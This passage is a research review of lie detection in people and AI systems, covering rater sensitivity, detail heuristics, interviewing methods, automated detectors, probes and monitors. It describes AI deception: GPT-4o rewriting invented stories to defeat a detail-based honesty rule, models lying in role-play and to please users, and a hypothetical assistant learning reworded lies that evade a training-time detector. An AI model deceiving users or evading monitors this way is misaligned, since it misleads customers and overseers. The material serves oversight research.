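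Greater suspicion alone can't explain these results, because it would also have made judges believe clearly fewer truths. Both kinds of course seem to have improved sensitivity. Courses in signs of lying also reduced the truth bias, while courses in signs of truthfulness increased it. The estimates come from six experiments on signs of lying and four on signs of truthfulness. All the courses in signs of truthfulness taught content cues, so their higher d′ may come from better cues rather than from looking for truth.

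Training can move the criterion even when it teaches nothing useful. In 2009, Jaume Masip and colleagues taught some people worthless signs of lying and others worthless signs of truthfulness. Each group shifted strongly towards the answer it had learned to look for. So if a company's raters flag more clips after a course, that doesn't show the course worked. To find out, the company would have to test them on labelled clips and calculate d′.

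Training in the Reid technique made students less accurate in Kassin and Fong's 1999 experiment, but in 2009 Blair found that it greatly improved accuracy in judging interviews from real theft cases.

### What a warning does

Warning people about lies takes much less effort than training them to detect lies. In 1990, Timothy Levine and Steven McCornack told people that they might hear lies. Levine (2021) recalls in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that this reduced the truth bias but didn't remove it, and a 2011 replication found the same. Suspicious judges caught more lies but believed fewer truths, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

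If a warning removed the average judge's truth bias completely but left d′ at 0.20, the judge would catch 54% of lies instead of 47%, but would believe only 54% of truths instead of 61%. Accuracy on an equal mix of lies and truths would stay at 54%. A warning may still be worthwhile where a missed lie does much more harm than a false alarm, as when a voice assistant handles bank transfers.

### Judging only the detail

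Most courses teach several cues, which judges must then combine. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, told judges to rate how detailed a statement was and ignore everything else.

In the first experiments, students described what they had just done on a university campus. The liars had actually carried out a mock theft of an exam. Some judges rated each statement's truthfulness from −100 to +100 and gave truths and lies nearly the same average score (27 and 25). Others rated only the amount of detail and gave truths an average of 37 and lies 15.

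Verschuere and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each statement and used a cut-off chosen in one experiment to separate lies from truths in another. This method classified 65–67% of statements correctly with ratings of detail, compared with 50–52% with ratings of truthfulness. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 69–70%, with ratings of how many details someone could check, such as a card payment or a named witness. These figures overstate how accurate one judge would be, because each detail score was the average of roughly 10 to 16 people's ratings.

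The rule also worked in live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 students and believed anyone whose account they scored 6 or more out of 10 for detail. They correctly classified 91% of the honest students and 67% of the liars, a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.20 for the average judge. However, the experiment was small, and the interviewers encouraged everyone to give a long account.

Ignoring cues other than detail may improve accuracy less than Verschuere and colleagues thought. In their last two experiments, judges who used detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for judges who also considered three other cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Judges with an explicit rule for turning a detail score into a verdict were right 67% of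 the time, compared with 64.2% for those using four cues. Without that rule, judges who used detail alone were right 62.4% of the time, so they no longer did better than those using four cues. All three groups did much better than unaided judges usually do.

The rule also worked less well on different material. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 505 written stories about memorable events. Roughly half were true, and other people had invented the rest from summaries of true stories. Judges gave the true stories 6.73 out of 10 for detail and the invented ones 6.23. A randomly chosen true story seemed more detailed than a randomly chosen invented one about 58% of the time, compared with about 72% in the campus experiments. Some of that drop probably comes from averaging only about three judges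 per story.

### How a fluent model defeats the rule

Kleinberg and colleagues next had GPT-4o, a language model, rewrite the invented stories. They told it that readers would take detail as a sign of truth, and asked it to make the stories seem more truthful while keeping them a similar length. Judges then rated the invented stories 6.93 for detail and the true ones 6.87, so judging by detail no longer separated them.

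The model achieved this even though its rewritten stories were shorter than the true ones, averaging 242 words compared with 360. Another group of readers thought the rewritten versions followed as realistically from the original summaries as the human inventions did.

Unaided judgement was no more reliable. When an earlier model, GPT-4-turbo, was told only to rewrite the lies to appear truthful, people who rated truthfulness directly scored the lies higher (6.34) than the truths (5.88).

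The rewriting defeated the detail rule only when it targeted that rule. When Kleinberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to fool a word-counting program instead, judges could still use detail to tell truths from lies (7.07 against 6.53). Keeping the rule secret would not protect it if raters reward detailed answers and the developer trains on their choices, because the assistant will then learn to give detail without anyone telling it the rule.

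Verschuere and colleagues tested the rule of judging honesty by detail only on accounts of past events from people who could describe them, and they warn that liars with more at stake may add detail. A voice assistant quoting a returns deadline isn't recalling an event, and the honest answer may be just "30 days". Unlike most human liars, a language model can also invent details as easily as it reports real ones.

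Rating how many details someone could check is no safer unless the rater checks them, because a model can invent a clause number that sounds easy to look up.

### Questions that make people's lies easier to detect

Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggested that changing the interview could help more than changing the judge. One such change is the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer withholds what they know until the speaker has committed to a story.

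Suppose a shop manager suspects a clerk of stealing from the stockroom, and a camera recorded the clerk entering at three o'clock. The manager first asks for an account of the afternoon without mentioning the camera, then asks questions that cover the innocent explanations, such as whether the clerk fetched any stock or lent someone a key. The manager reveals the recording only after these questions, and asks the clerk to explain it.

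An innocent clerk has little reason to hide the visit and will probably mention it. A guilty clerk may leave it out or deny it, and so contradict the recording. If the manager had started with the recording, the guilty clerk could have claimed to be fetching bags.

This method can work even if the liar looks calm, but it requires evidence that the liar doesn't know about. It can also mislead the manager if an innocent clerk has forgotten going in.

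Other methods assume that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. An interviewer can add to that effort by asking for the story in reverse order, in the hope that a liar will struggle more than an honest person. Another method is to ask unexpected questions. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together may have agreed on what they ate but not on where the door was, so an interviewer can ask each of them separately where it was. The interviewer can also encourage people to say more, because an honest person should have more to add.

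Researchers dispute how much these methods help. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* gives a single figure of around 70% for two quite different techniques, strategic interviewing and structured statement analysis. In the "cognitive approach", interviewers make the task mentally harder for the speaker, ask unexpected questions and encourage the speaker to talk. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated its accuracy at 60%, or 55% after correcting for successful experiments being published more often than failed ones. An accuracy of 60% would justify some extra work, but 55% is hardly better than the usual 54% without the approach. No statistical correction can establish exactly what the missing experiments found, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

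### Which questions would work on an AI system?

Of these methods, withholding evidence seems the most promising for AI systems, because it depends on what the speaker knows rather than on nerves or effort. A tester could ask the shop's assistant for the returns deadline without revealing that they have the policy, then ask which document the deadline comes from and whether it applies to all goods. If the assistant has an outdated policy, it will probably give that policy's deadline, and the tester can confirm this from the system's records. If it has the current policy and still says 14 days, the tester can rule out an outdated policy as the explanation.

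The assistant's reaction when the tester finally reveals the policy is weaker evidence. Models may abandon even correct answers when challenged, so an immediate apology doesn't show that the first answer was a lie. A better check, which police interviewers can't run on a suspect, is to reset the conversation, reveal the policy at the start, and see whether the assistant still gives the wrong deadline.

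Increasing the mental effort needed to answer is a less promising approach. A difficult additional task might make a model contradict itself, but it could also make honest answers worse. The method would help only if it affected deceptive answers more, and researchers would have to show this for each model. Encouraging a model to say more may just produce more fluent detail.

Unexpected questions also work less well on a model than on a person, because a model can invent an unexpected detail, such as the position of a restaurant's door, as easily as it can invent the menu. They may still expose contradictions if the tester asks them in separate conversations that don't share a memory, but a contradiction isn't necessarily evidence of deception.

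### Follow-up questions for language models

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) developed a lie-detection method with no real equivalent in human interviews. They counted a model's answer as a lie if it was wrong but the model answered the same question correctly under ordinary conditions. After each answer, they asked the model 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some were simple factual questions, and others were ambiguous or nonsensical.

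The researchers asked each question separately, then reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie before asking the next. They used a simple statistical model to combine the yes and no answers into a probability that the original statement was a lie. They fitted this model on honest and false answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model they had instructed either to lie or to tell the truth.

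When the researchers directly asked GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?", it never admitted lying, and under various follow-up questions it stood by its lies more than 80% of the time. The indirect questions worked very well on the same kind of lie. On new topics, the method scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer more than 99% of the time. The figure was 98% when the researchers instructed the model to lie about only one topic, which is closer to an assistant that lies only about refunds.

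More realistic lies were harder to catch. In 52 role-playing scenarios, the model had a reason to lie but wasn't told to. In one, it played a pet-shop salesperson with a quota and told a customer that an unhealthy breed of dog was known for its robust health. The method ranked lies above honest answers 76% of the time in these scenarios. When a model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user, it did so only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of its actual answers raised this to 74%, but an ordinary caller can't see those probabilities.

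The questions also seemed to separate lies from mistakes, the distinction listeners find hardest. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the method still gave a low probability of lying. This may be partly because the method detects whether a model is likely to keep lying. Its scores closely tracked how often models lied in their next answers. It could therefore miss a lie if the model had instructions to be truthful afterwards, and could flag a model that had instructions to lie but hadn't yet done so.

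These were text models from 2023 and earlier, and newer ones may respond to the questions differently. The researchers didn't test lies that models learn through reward training, such as giving a false deadline because calls that ended without a refund were rewarded. They also didn't fully understand why the nonsensical questions worked. Even where the method ranked lies correctly, a tester would need labelled examples to set the cut-off score for a lie, because some of the experiments needed different cut-offs.

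### Correcting the reported rate

If a company can't improve its raters, it might still estimate how often the assistant deceives people by correcting for their known errors. Raters flag some deceptive clips correctly and some honest clips by mistake. Specificity is the share of honest clips that they pass as honest, so:

flagged rate = hit rate × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

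true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (hit rate + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, the rater flagged 26 of 100 voice assistant clips, with a hit rate of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected estimate is (0.26 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.06/0.30 = 20%, which matches the true rate.

For Bond and DePaulo's average judge, the hit rate is 0.47 and the specificity is 0.61. The bottom of the fraction is then only 0.08, so a small change in the flagged rate has a large effect:

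flagged rate of 40%: 0.01/0.08 = 12.5% deceptive

flagged rate of 41%: 0.02/0.08 = 25% deceptive

Flagging one more clip in every hundred doubles the estimate. With 1,000 independent judgements and a flagged rate of 40%, the estimate's 95% margin of error would be about ±38 percentage points. Reducing it to ±5 points would take about 58,000 judgements.

Those margins hold only if the company knows its raters' hit rate and specificity exactly. For raters this insensitive, the correction is nearly useless. If the true specificity were 0.60 instead of 0.61, a flagged rate of 40% would imply no deception. The company would have to measure both rates on labelled clips, and they could change whenever it introduced a new voice or a different kind of call.

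With better raters, statistical calibration could be valuable for tracking the overall rate of deceptive calls from month to month. It still wouldn't show which calls were deceptive, so nobody could use it to warn a particular customer.

### What calibration can't supply

A company can also calibrate the raters themselves by telling them the base rate or showing them how often they were right. Police investigators became less inclined to believe confessions once they knew that half were false, but they didn't get better at identifying the false ones. Calibration can correct a rater's criterion in this way but can't make up for a lack of sensitivity.

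Raters could also learn to report calibrated probabilities. Suppose that one clip in five is deceptive. With Bond and DePaulo's hit and false-alarm rates, about 23% of the clips a rater flagged would be deceptive, and about 18% of those the rater passed. A perfectly calibrated rater would therefore put the probability of deception at 23% for the flagged clips and 18% for the rest. This is much better than being sure of every accusation, and might stop a company from acting on weak evidence. But the two probabilities are too close to help much in deciding which calls to investigate.

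### Pooling nine raters

Several raters can provide more sensitivity than one. Suppose nine people rate how suspicious each clip sounds, and their errors are independent. Averaging their ratings leaves the difference between lies and truths unchanged, but divides the random variation by the square root of nine, which is three. Sensitivity therefore triples:

d′ = 0.20 × √9 ≈ 0.61

The result is 0.61 rather than 0.60 because the average judge's d′ is slightly above 0.20. If half the clips are deceptive, the best accuracy with a d′ of 0.61 is about 62%, compared with 54% for one rater. A simple majority vote would reach only about 60%, because it ignores how suspicious each rater was. The company would need to average ratings from about 68 independent raters per clip to reach 80%.

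Averaging raters' judgments would also make the corrected rate more stable. With nine raters and a neutral criterion, each extra percentage point of flagged clips would change the estimate by about 4 percentage points instead of 12.5.

However, judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. Levine points out that judges tend to misjudge the same speakers. Raters who all hear the same synthetic voice may also share a bias.

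The loss can be large. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, then for k raters:

pooled d′ = single d′ × √(k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ])

With a correlation of 0.25 between raters, nine raters would have a d′ of about 0.35 and a best accuracy of 57%. Even an unlimited number of raters could reach only about 58%. If individual raters have no sensitivity, pooling their judgments can't create any, which may be why LieCatcher's raters were right barely half the time even when all three agreed.

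The company could give its raters different evidence to reduce the errors they share. Some could read a transcript without hearing the voice, while others could compare the answers with the returns policy.

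## Do automated detectors correct the errors of human judges?

An automated lie detector, software that labels statements deceptive or truthful, could give raters a second opinion. It might help even if it were no more accurate than the raters, as long as it made different mistakes. A company could also replace its raters with the detector, or use a detector that examines the assistant's reasoning and internal activity as well as its answers.

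### Detectors that advise people

In 2021, Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere tested software that classified 69% of statements correctly by itself. When they let people overrule its verdicts or adjust them within limits, accuracy fell to about chance, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, studied who would want an automated lie detector and how it would change their accusations. They asked 986 people to each write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus for being believed. They used these statements to train a detector based on Google's language model BERT, which correctly classified 67% of the statements held out from training.

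Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each and earned £0.50 if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. A quarter had no detector, and another quarter automatically saw the detector's verdict. The rest could buy the verdict for £0.05, but the researchers withheld it from half of this group and refunded anyone who had paid.

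The table gives results for each group and for the detector alone. The hit rates, false-alarm rates, d′ and c were calculated from the published figures.

| | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 15.7% | 22.7% | 46.5% | −0.26 | 0.88 |
| Verdict for sale but withheld | 21.6% | 24.7% | 48.4% | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| Verdict for sale | 32.5% | 31.0% | 50.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
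| Verdict shown to everyone | 36.9% | 23.9% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Detector alone | 80.8% | 47.1% | 66.9% | 0.94 | −0.40 |

Without a detector, people accused only 19% of the writers of lying and did no better than guessing. When everyone saw the detector's verdict, they caught more than twice as many lies, with almost no increase in false accusations. They were still far worse than the detector at telling lies from truths, accepting 87% of its "true" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts.

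About a third of the people who could buy the detector's verdict did so. Those who received it accepted 85% of the verdicts that a writer was lying, and so accused 58% of writers of lying, compared with 20% among people who hadn't asked for it. The buyers weren't clearly more suspicious to begin with. When the researchers withheld the verdict, people who had asked for it accused 28% of writers and the others accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

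Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who wouldn't ask for a detector's verdict ignore it if they see it anyway. The figures fit this well. If 31% of people followed the detector as closely as those who bought its verdict, and everyone else kept accusing 20% of writers, a "lie" verdict would lead to an accusation 40% of the time, as it did when everyone saw the verdict. But if this were the full explanation, the group that all saw the verdict should have been no more accurate than the group that could buy it. It was 5.7 percentage points more accurate, though this gap could be due to chance.

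### Resistance to confident accusations

The experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* varied the detector's accuracy and apparent confidence. Each of the 373 participants read ten accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. Each account came with a rating from −50 (confidently "lie") to +50 (confidently "true"). The researchers had invented the ratings so that they were correct 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other, and they told each group how accurate its ratings were. Participants then gave their own rating on the same scale.

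Participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's when it called an account a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called an account true. The more confident the detector was that an account was a lie, the further participants moved from its rating. The researchers had expected people to follow an accurate detector more closely when it was confident.

Part of this result may come from the scale. Someone who always went 60% of the way from zero to the detector's rating would end up 4 points from a rating of −10 and 18 points from a rating of −45, even though they trusted both equally. The slider also started at zero, which may have encouraged cautious answers. But neither feature explains why people departed further from accusations than from "true" verdicts, so the evidence for that difference is stronger.

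The participants' ratings also distinguished true accounts from false ones less well than the accurate detector's own ratings. The detector rated a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen false one about 90% of the time, while participants did so 76% of the time. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to d′ values of about 1.8 and 1.0. With the poor detector, the figures were 54% for the detector and 57% for participants, a difference that could be due to chance.

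These participants still did much better than people usually do without help. The experiment had no unaided group, but the group with the nearly useless detector gives a rough idea of how one would have performed. Judging by that group, the accurate detector helped people a great deal, although they would have done even better by copying its answers. A company that needs a person to make the final decision could therefore benefit from such a detector.

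### Telling people how good the detector is

A detector can also make people worse at spotting lies, as Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. They gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Two were lying, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Each participant judged five transcripts, then saw an AI system's guesses and could change their answers to match.

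The guesses came from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose the transcripts so that its advice was correct on one, two or three of the five. They told half the participants how accurate it was.

| Adviser's accuracy | Change in participants' accuracy, quality hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, quality disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | −2 points | +2 points |
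| 60% | +10 points | +10 points |

Only the 5-point loss and the two 10-point gains were statistically significant. When participants didn't know the adviser's quality, they switched to its guess in 22–25% of cases, whether it was good or bad. On average they expected it to be right about three times out of five. Telling them its quality made them rely less on the two weaker advisers but not more on the best one. When they knew the best adviser was right 60% of the time, they finished with 46% correct, so they could have gained another 14 points by copying its every guess.

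Telling raters how accurate a detector is seems useful mainly as protection against a poor detector, but a single accuracy figure may not be enough. Von Schenk and colleagues' detector was 67% accurate when half the statements were lies. If only 5% were lies, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give an accuracy of 54%, and only about 8% of the statements it flagged as lies would be lies. Raters therefore need to know how often flagged statements are lies in the kind of calls they are checking.

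### Why people resist accusations

People may reject a detector's verdict because they think they are better judges. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, participants who rated their own ability above the detector's departed further from its ratings (r = 0.34). Even participants who knew the detector was 89% accurate rated themselves slightly better on average. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants were also overconfident. Those with the best adviser felt about 60% sure of their first guesses, but only 37% of those guesses were correct.

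Truth-default theory, not overconfidence, explains why people accept a detector's "true" verdicts more readily than its accusations. People presume that others are honest, and an unexplained accusation may not be enough to overcome that presumption.

People may also believe the accusation but hesitate to repeat it, because a false accusation harms the accused and embarrasses the accuser. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, an accusation could cost the writer money. They suggest that a detector makes accusing easier by letting people pass the responsibility to the software. That would fit the buyers' willingness to follow the detector. But people who said they would feel guiltier about a false accusation were no more or less likely to ask for its verdict. People were more likely to ask if they thought the detector was better than they were.

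Participants in the other experiment were not told of any consequences for the writers, but they still resisted accusations. People can therefore resist accusations even without an immediate penalty, although they may be cautious out of habit from everyday life.

If people are cautious mainly because an accusation could harm the accused, they should accept accusations against a machine more readily. A voice assistant has no bonus to lose, and most people probably don't worry about damaging its reputation. But a caller might still feel rude challenging a warm, human-sounding voice, and a rater might worry about making trouble for the assistant's developers. Overconfidence and the truth default could also remain. None of these experiments told participants that the accused was an AI system, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

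Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same statements and detector verdicts, but telling one group that people wrote the statements and another that an AI system did. They would need to tell both groups how many statements were lies, since people may expect a machine to be wrong more or less often than a person. They could tell a third group that people wrote the statements but that accusations would have no consequences. If this group accepted as many of the detector's accusations as the group told that an AI system wrote them, the social consequences of accusing someone would be a good explanation.

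It is sometimes sensible to reject a detector's accusations when lies are rare. If 5% of statements are lies, and a detector correctly classifies 89% of lies and 89% of truths, only about 30% of its accusations will be correct. Someone who rejects most of those accusations will be right more often than someone who accepts them all, but will also dismiss most of the lies the detector caught.

### Detectors that judge alone

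If people make a good detector worse, a company could let the detector decide alone. General-purpose AI models need no special training for this, but they have biases of their own. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, describes 12 experiments by David Markowitz and Timothy Levine with more than 19,000 simulated judges. Each judge was an AI model that played a character, watched or listened to a recording of a person, and decided whether that person was lying.

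In one experiment, the AI judges correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.21, almost the same as that of Bond and DePaulo's average human judge (0.20), and a criterion of about −0.97, which indicates a strong bias towards answering "lie". At these rates, the AI judges would be right 53% of the time if half the statements were lies, and 23% of the time if only 5% were.

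The model's bias also depended on the material. Markowitz and Levine report in their later paper that the model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, tended to judge that students questioned about cheating were lying and that people describing their friends were telling the truth. Asking it to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or bias. Newer models may behave differently.

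In the 2026 paper, Markowitz and Levine tested whether theories of deception would help language models detect lies. For each of seven theories, they built a tool that searched works on that theory, most of them recommended by its leading researchers. The tool retrieved six relevant passages for each statement, which a model read before judging whether the statement was a lie. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek on 700 written statements and transcripts, half of them lies.

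The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them. They called 57.0% of statements true with the passages and 59.7% without. The models in both conditions also had a short summary of the theory, and the experiment had no group without any theory, so this comparison shows only that the extra reading didn't make them more accurate.

The choice of theory affected the models' bias much more than their accuracy. The models called 32.2% of statements true when they used the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people give details someone could check, and 88.1% when they used truth-default theory. Average accuracy for the seven theories ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. The theories therefore mostly changed how readily the models called a statement true, much as a warning or a worthless training course can do with people.

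Accuracy sometimes varied more than the averages show. For one set of interviews about cheating, it ranged from about 30% to 73%, depending on the theory. A score well below 50% suggests that the model picked up a useful clue in the statements but interpreted it backwards. A developer who knew this could reverse the verdicts for those interviews, but doing the same for other interviews might make the verdicts less accurate.

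### High scores on some kinds of lie

Miah and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that AI models detected human lies well in some datasets and poorly in others. When given some labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly classified about 80% of transcripts from court trials and 75% of hotel reviews. It scored 56% on transcripts of laboratory recordings in which people described someone they liked or disliked. A smaller model, which the researchers trained specifically on deceptive reviews, reached 92% on the hotel reviews.

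The better scores may not measure lie detection alone. Miah and colleagues based their trial labels largely on verdicts, so a truthful defendant who was wrongly convicted could count as a liar. The honest hotel reviews came from travel websites and the false ones from people paid to write them, so a detector could tell the reviews apart by other differences between the two groups of writers.

The models also relied on some of the same cues as people. Miah and colleagues asked them to explain their verdicts and found that they often treated words such as "um" as signs of lying and specific detail as a sign of truth. In a sample of 86 reviews where one model cited detail in its explanation, it called all 67 sparse reviews deceptive, although 13 were honest, and all 19 detailed ones truthful, although 7 were lies. Asking for explanations did not consistently improve accuracy.

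A general-purpose audio model given no examples classified 67% of the trial clips correctly from the sound, but only 49% of the laboratory clips. Its scores suggest it gave almost every laboratory clip the same answer. A smaller network trained on the laboratory recordings scored 62% from sound alone. The recordings seem to contain some information about lying that the general-purpose model didn't use, although the smaller network may have learned cues that work only for those speakers.

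### Audio models that rely on the words

An audio model can process speech directly, so it might catch a misleading tone that a transcript leaves out. But when it receives both sound and text, it may rely too much on the text. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested this with 57,602 short recordings and altered transcripts. For example, a recording of "three cats" might come with a transcript that read "five cats". Billa warned the model that the transcript might be wrong and told it to answer from what it heard.

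Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time, and an audio version of GPT-4o did so 23.2% of the time. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, so that the models had to choose between two texts, the rates fell to 1.6% for Gemini and 0.9% for GPT-4o. The models had answered more than 90% of questions correctly from the recording alone, so failure to understand the audio doesn't explain most of the mistakes.

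How often Gemini followed the false text depended heavily on the instructions. In English and Japanese, it did so in 19.0% of cases with the usual warning, but in only 3.8% when Billa described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Requiring the model to transcribe the audio before answering raised the figure to 33%. A company that asks the model for a transcript to check its work might unintentionally make it rely less on the audio.

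Unlike Billa, who changed the words, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) changed only the voice in *SpeakerSleuth*. They gave 12 audio models five recordings of one person's lines from a conversation. In some cases, they had replaced the voice in one line with one of the opposite gender or one similar to the original speaker's. The task was to determine whether the speaker was the same throughout.

Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 71.6% of the gender changes and wrongly reported a change in 26.1% of the unaltered conversations, for a d′ of about 1.2. When Lee and colleagues added the other speakers' lines as text, the model detected only 46.8% of the changes and raised false alarms in 65.5% of the unaltered conversations, so its d′ fell below zero. Most of the other models made the opposite error, labelling nearly every conversation consistent even when it contained an obvious change of gender.

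Without the added text, the models often had trouble judging how different two voices had to be to count as a change. Some reported changes almost everywhere and others almost nowhere. Several did better when they could compare voices directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, picked which of three recordings best matched a speaker 81.5% of the time. A company might therefore get better results by asking an audio model which of two answers sounds more hurried than by asking whether a single answer sounds hurried.

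Although neither experiment tested deception, they show that a company shouldn't assume an audio model uses tone just because it has the recording. The company could check by giving the model the same words in different tones and seeing whether the verdict changes. Text-based detectors have a different weakness, since rewording a lie can lead them to classify it as honest.

### Detectors that examine the AI system

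Detectors of human lies can use only the speaker's words and behaviour, but an AI system's developer can also examine the process that produced an answer.

| What the detector examines | What it might find in the shop's assistant | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | A deadline that contradicts the returns policy or an earlier answer | An outdated policy, or a lie the assistant repeats consistently |
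| Written reasoning | A plan to quote 14 days to avoid a refund | A plan the model doesn't write down |
| Internal activity | A pattern that appeared when the model lied in earlier tests | A pattern linked to something else, such as playing a role |

The follow-up questions used by Pacchiardi and colleagues belong in the first row because the method requires only the model's answers. A monitor of written reasoning is usually another language model that reads the text a system produces while working out its answer.

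To build a detector that examines internal activity, often called a probe, a researcher runs the model on many honest and deceptive answers and records the numbers it computes at some stage of processing each one. The researcher then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new answer with internal values a₁, a₂ and so on, a simple probe calculates:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

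A higher score means the activity looks more like the deceptive examples. The weights w and the constant b come from the labelled answers, so the probe depends on those labels being right. If every deceptive example involved acting a part, the probe might learn to detect acting rather than deception.

A probe could in principle tell a lie from an honest mistake even when the two recordings are identical, because the AI's internal activity may differ. To show this, researchers would need to test the probe on both lies and honest mistakes, preferably of kinds it was not trained on.

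### What happens when a developer trains against a detector

A developer might also use a lie detector during training, so that raters don't reward lies they would otherwise miss. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, reported that this can make the system honest, but can also lead it to keep deceiving people in ways the detector doesn't catch.

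A hypothetical extension of the shop example shows how both could happen. Raters chose the lie "Of course, just bring it in" over an honest refusal in 56 of 100 comparisons. Suppose the detector catches this lie 90% of the time, and the developer records the honest answer as the winner whenever it does. The lie would then win 5.6% of comparisons, so training would almost eliminate it.

But suppose the assistant can also reword the lie in a way the detector never catches. Before training, it gives an honest answer 80% of the time, the plain lie 19% and the reworded lie 1%. The reworded lie still wins 56% of its comparisons with the honest answer. By the formula for training used earlier, with a β of 10, it would rise from 1% of answers to about 12%. The assistant would lie less than before, but anyone relying on the detector would wrongly conclude that it had stopped. With a β of 20, the reworded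 lie would make up about 61% of answers.

If the detector caught the reworded lie even 20% of the time, that lie would win only about 45% of comparisons, and training would make it rarer. In this example, any lie becomes rarer if the detector catches it more than about 11% of the time, as long as the detector doesn't also flag honest answers. A detector can therefore be useful in training without being very accurate, but it has to catch enough of every kind of lie the assistant might produce.

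The developer can reduce the risk by limiting how much training changes the assistant's behaviour. After training, the developer should test the assistant against evidence not used in training, such as the returns policy or a different detector, because a low score from the original detector could mean either that the assistant has become honest or that it has learned to avoid detection.

### What agreement with human labels can show

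Developers often judge a monitor by comparing its labels with people's. In one comparison from July 2026, a monitor matched human labels with an F1 score of about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison had no independent record of which cases were deceptive, so the score shows that the monitor could do much of the human labellers' work, but not that its labels or theirs were correct.

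Suppose 100 answers are deceptive and human labellers recognise 60 of them, with no false alarms. Measured against their labels, a monitor that flags the same 60 gets a perfect F1 score of 1, although it misses the other 40. A better monitor that flags all 100 scores only 0.75, because its 40 extra catches are counted as false alarms. A developer who chose the monitor that agreed more with the human labels would pick the worse one.

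A monitor that works well today may not work on the next model. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Anyone relying on written reasoning would therefore need to retest the monitor whenever the model changes, and include known lies that the reasoning doesn't mention.

### What each tool corrects

The table lists the tools by their effect on judgements of deception.

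| Tool | What it corrects | Tested on speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's verdict shown to every judge | Sensitivity, and part of the lean towards "true" | No, written statements |
| Detector's verdict available on request | Mostly the criterion, because buyers accuse more | No, written statements |
| Disclosure of the detector's accuracy | Neither directly, but it stops a bad detector from lowering accuracy | No, transcripts |
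| Language model given a theory of lying | Mostly the criterion, in a direction that depends on the theory | No, written statements and transcripts |
| General-purpose AI model judging alone | Neither reliably | Yes, human speech |
| Follow-up questions to an AI system | Sensitivity for some kinds of lie | No, written answers |
| Monitor of written reasoning | Possibly sensitivity, if the reasoning reveals the deception | No, it reads text |
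| Lie detector used in training | Neither, because it changes the assistant and not the judge | Not established |

The missing test is of deception in AI speech. Text-based tools could still check the words of any voice assistant, but not its tone.
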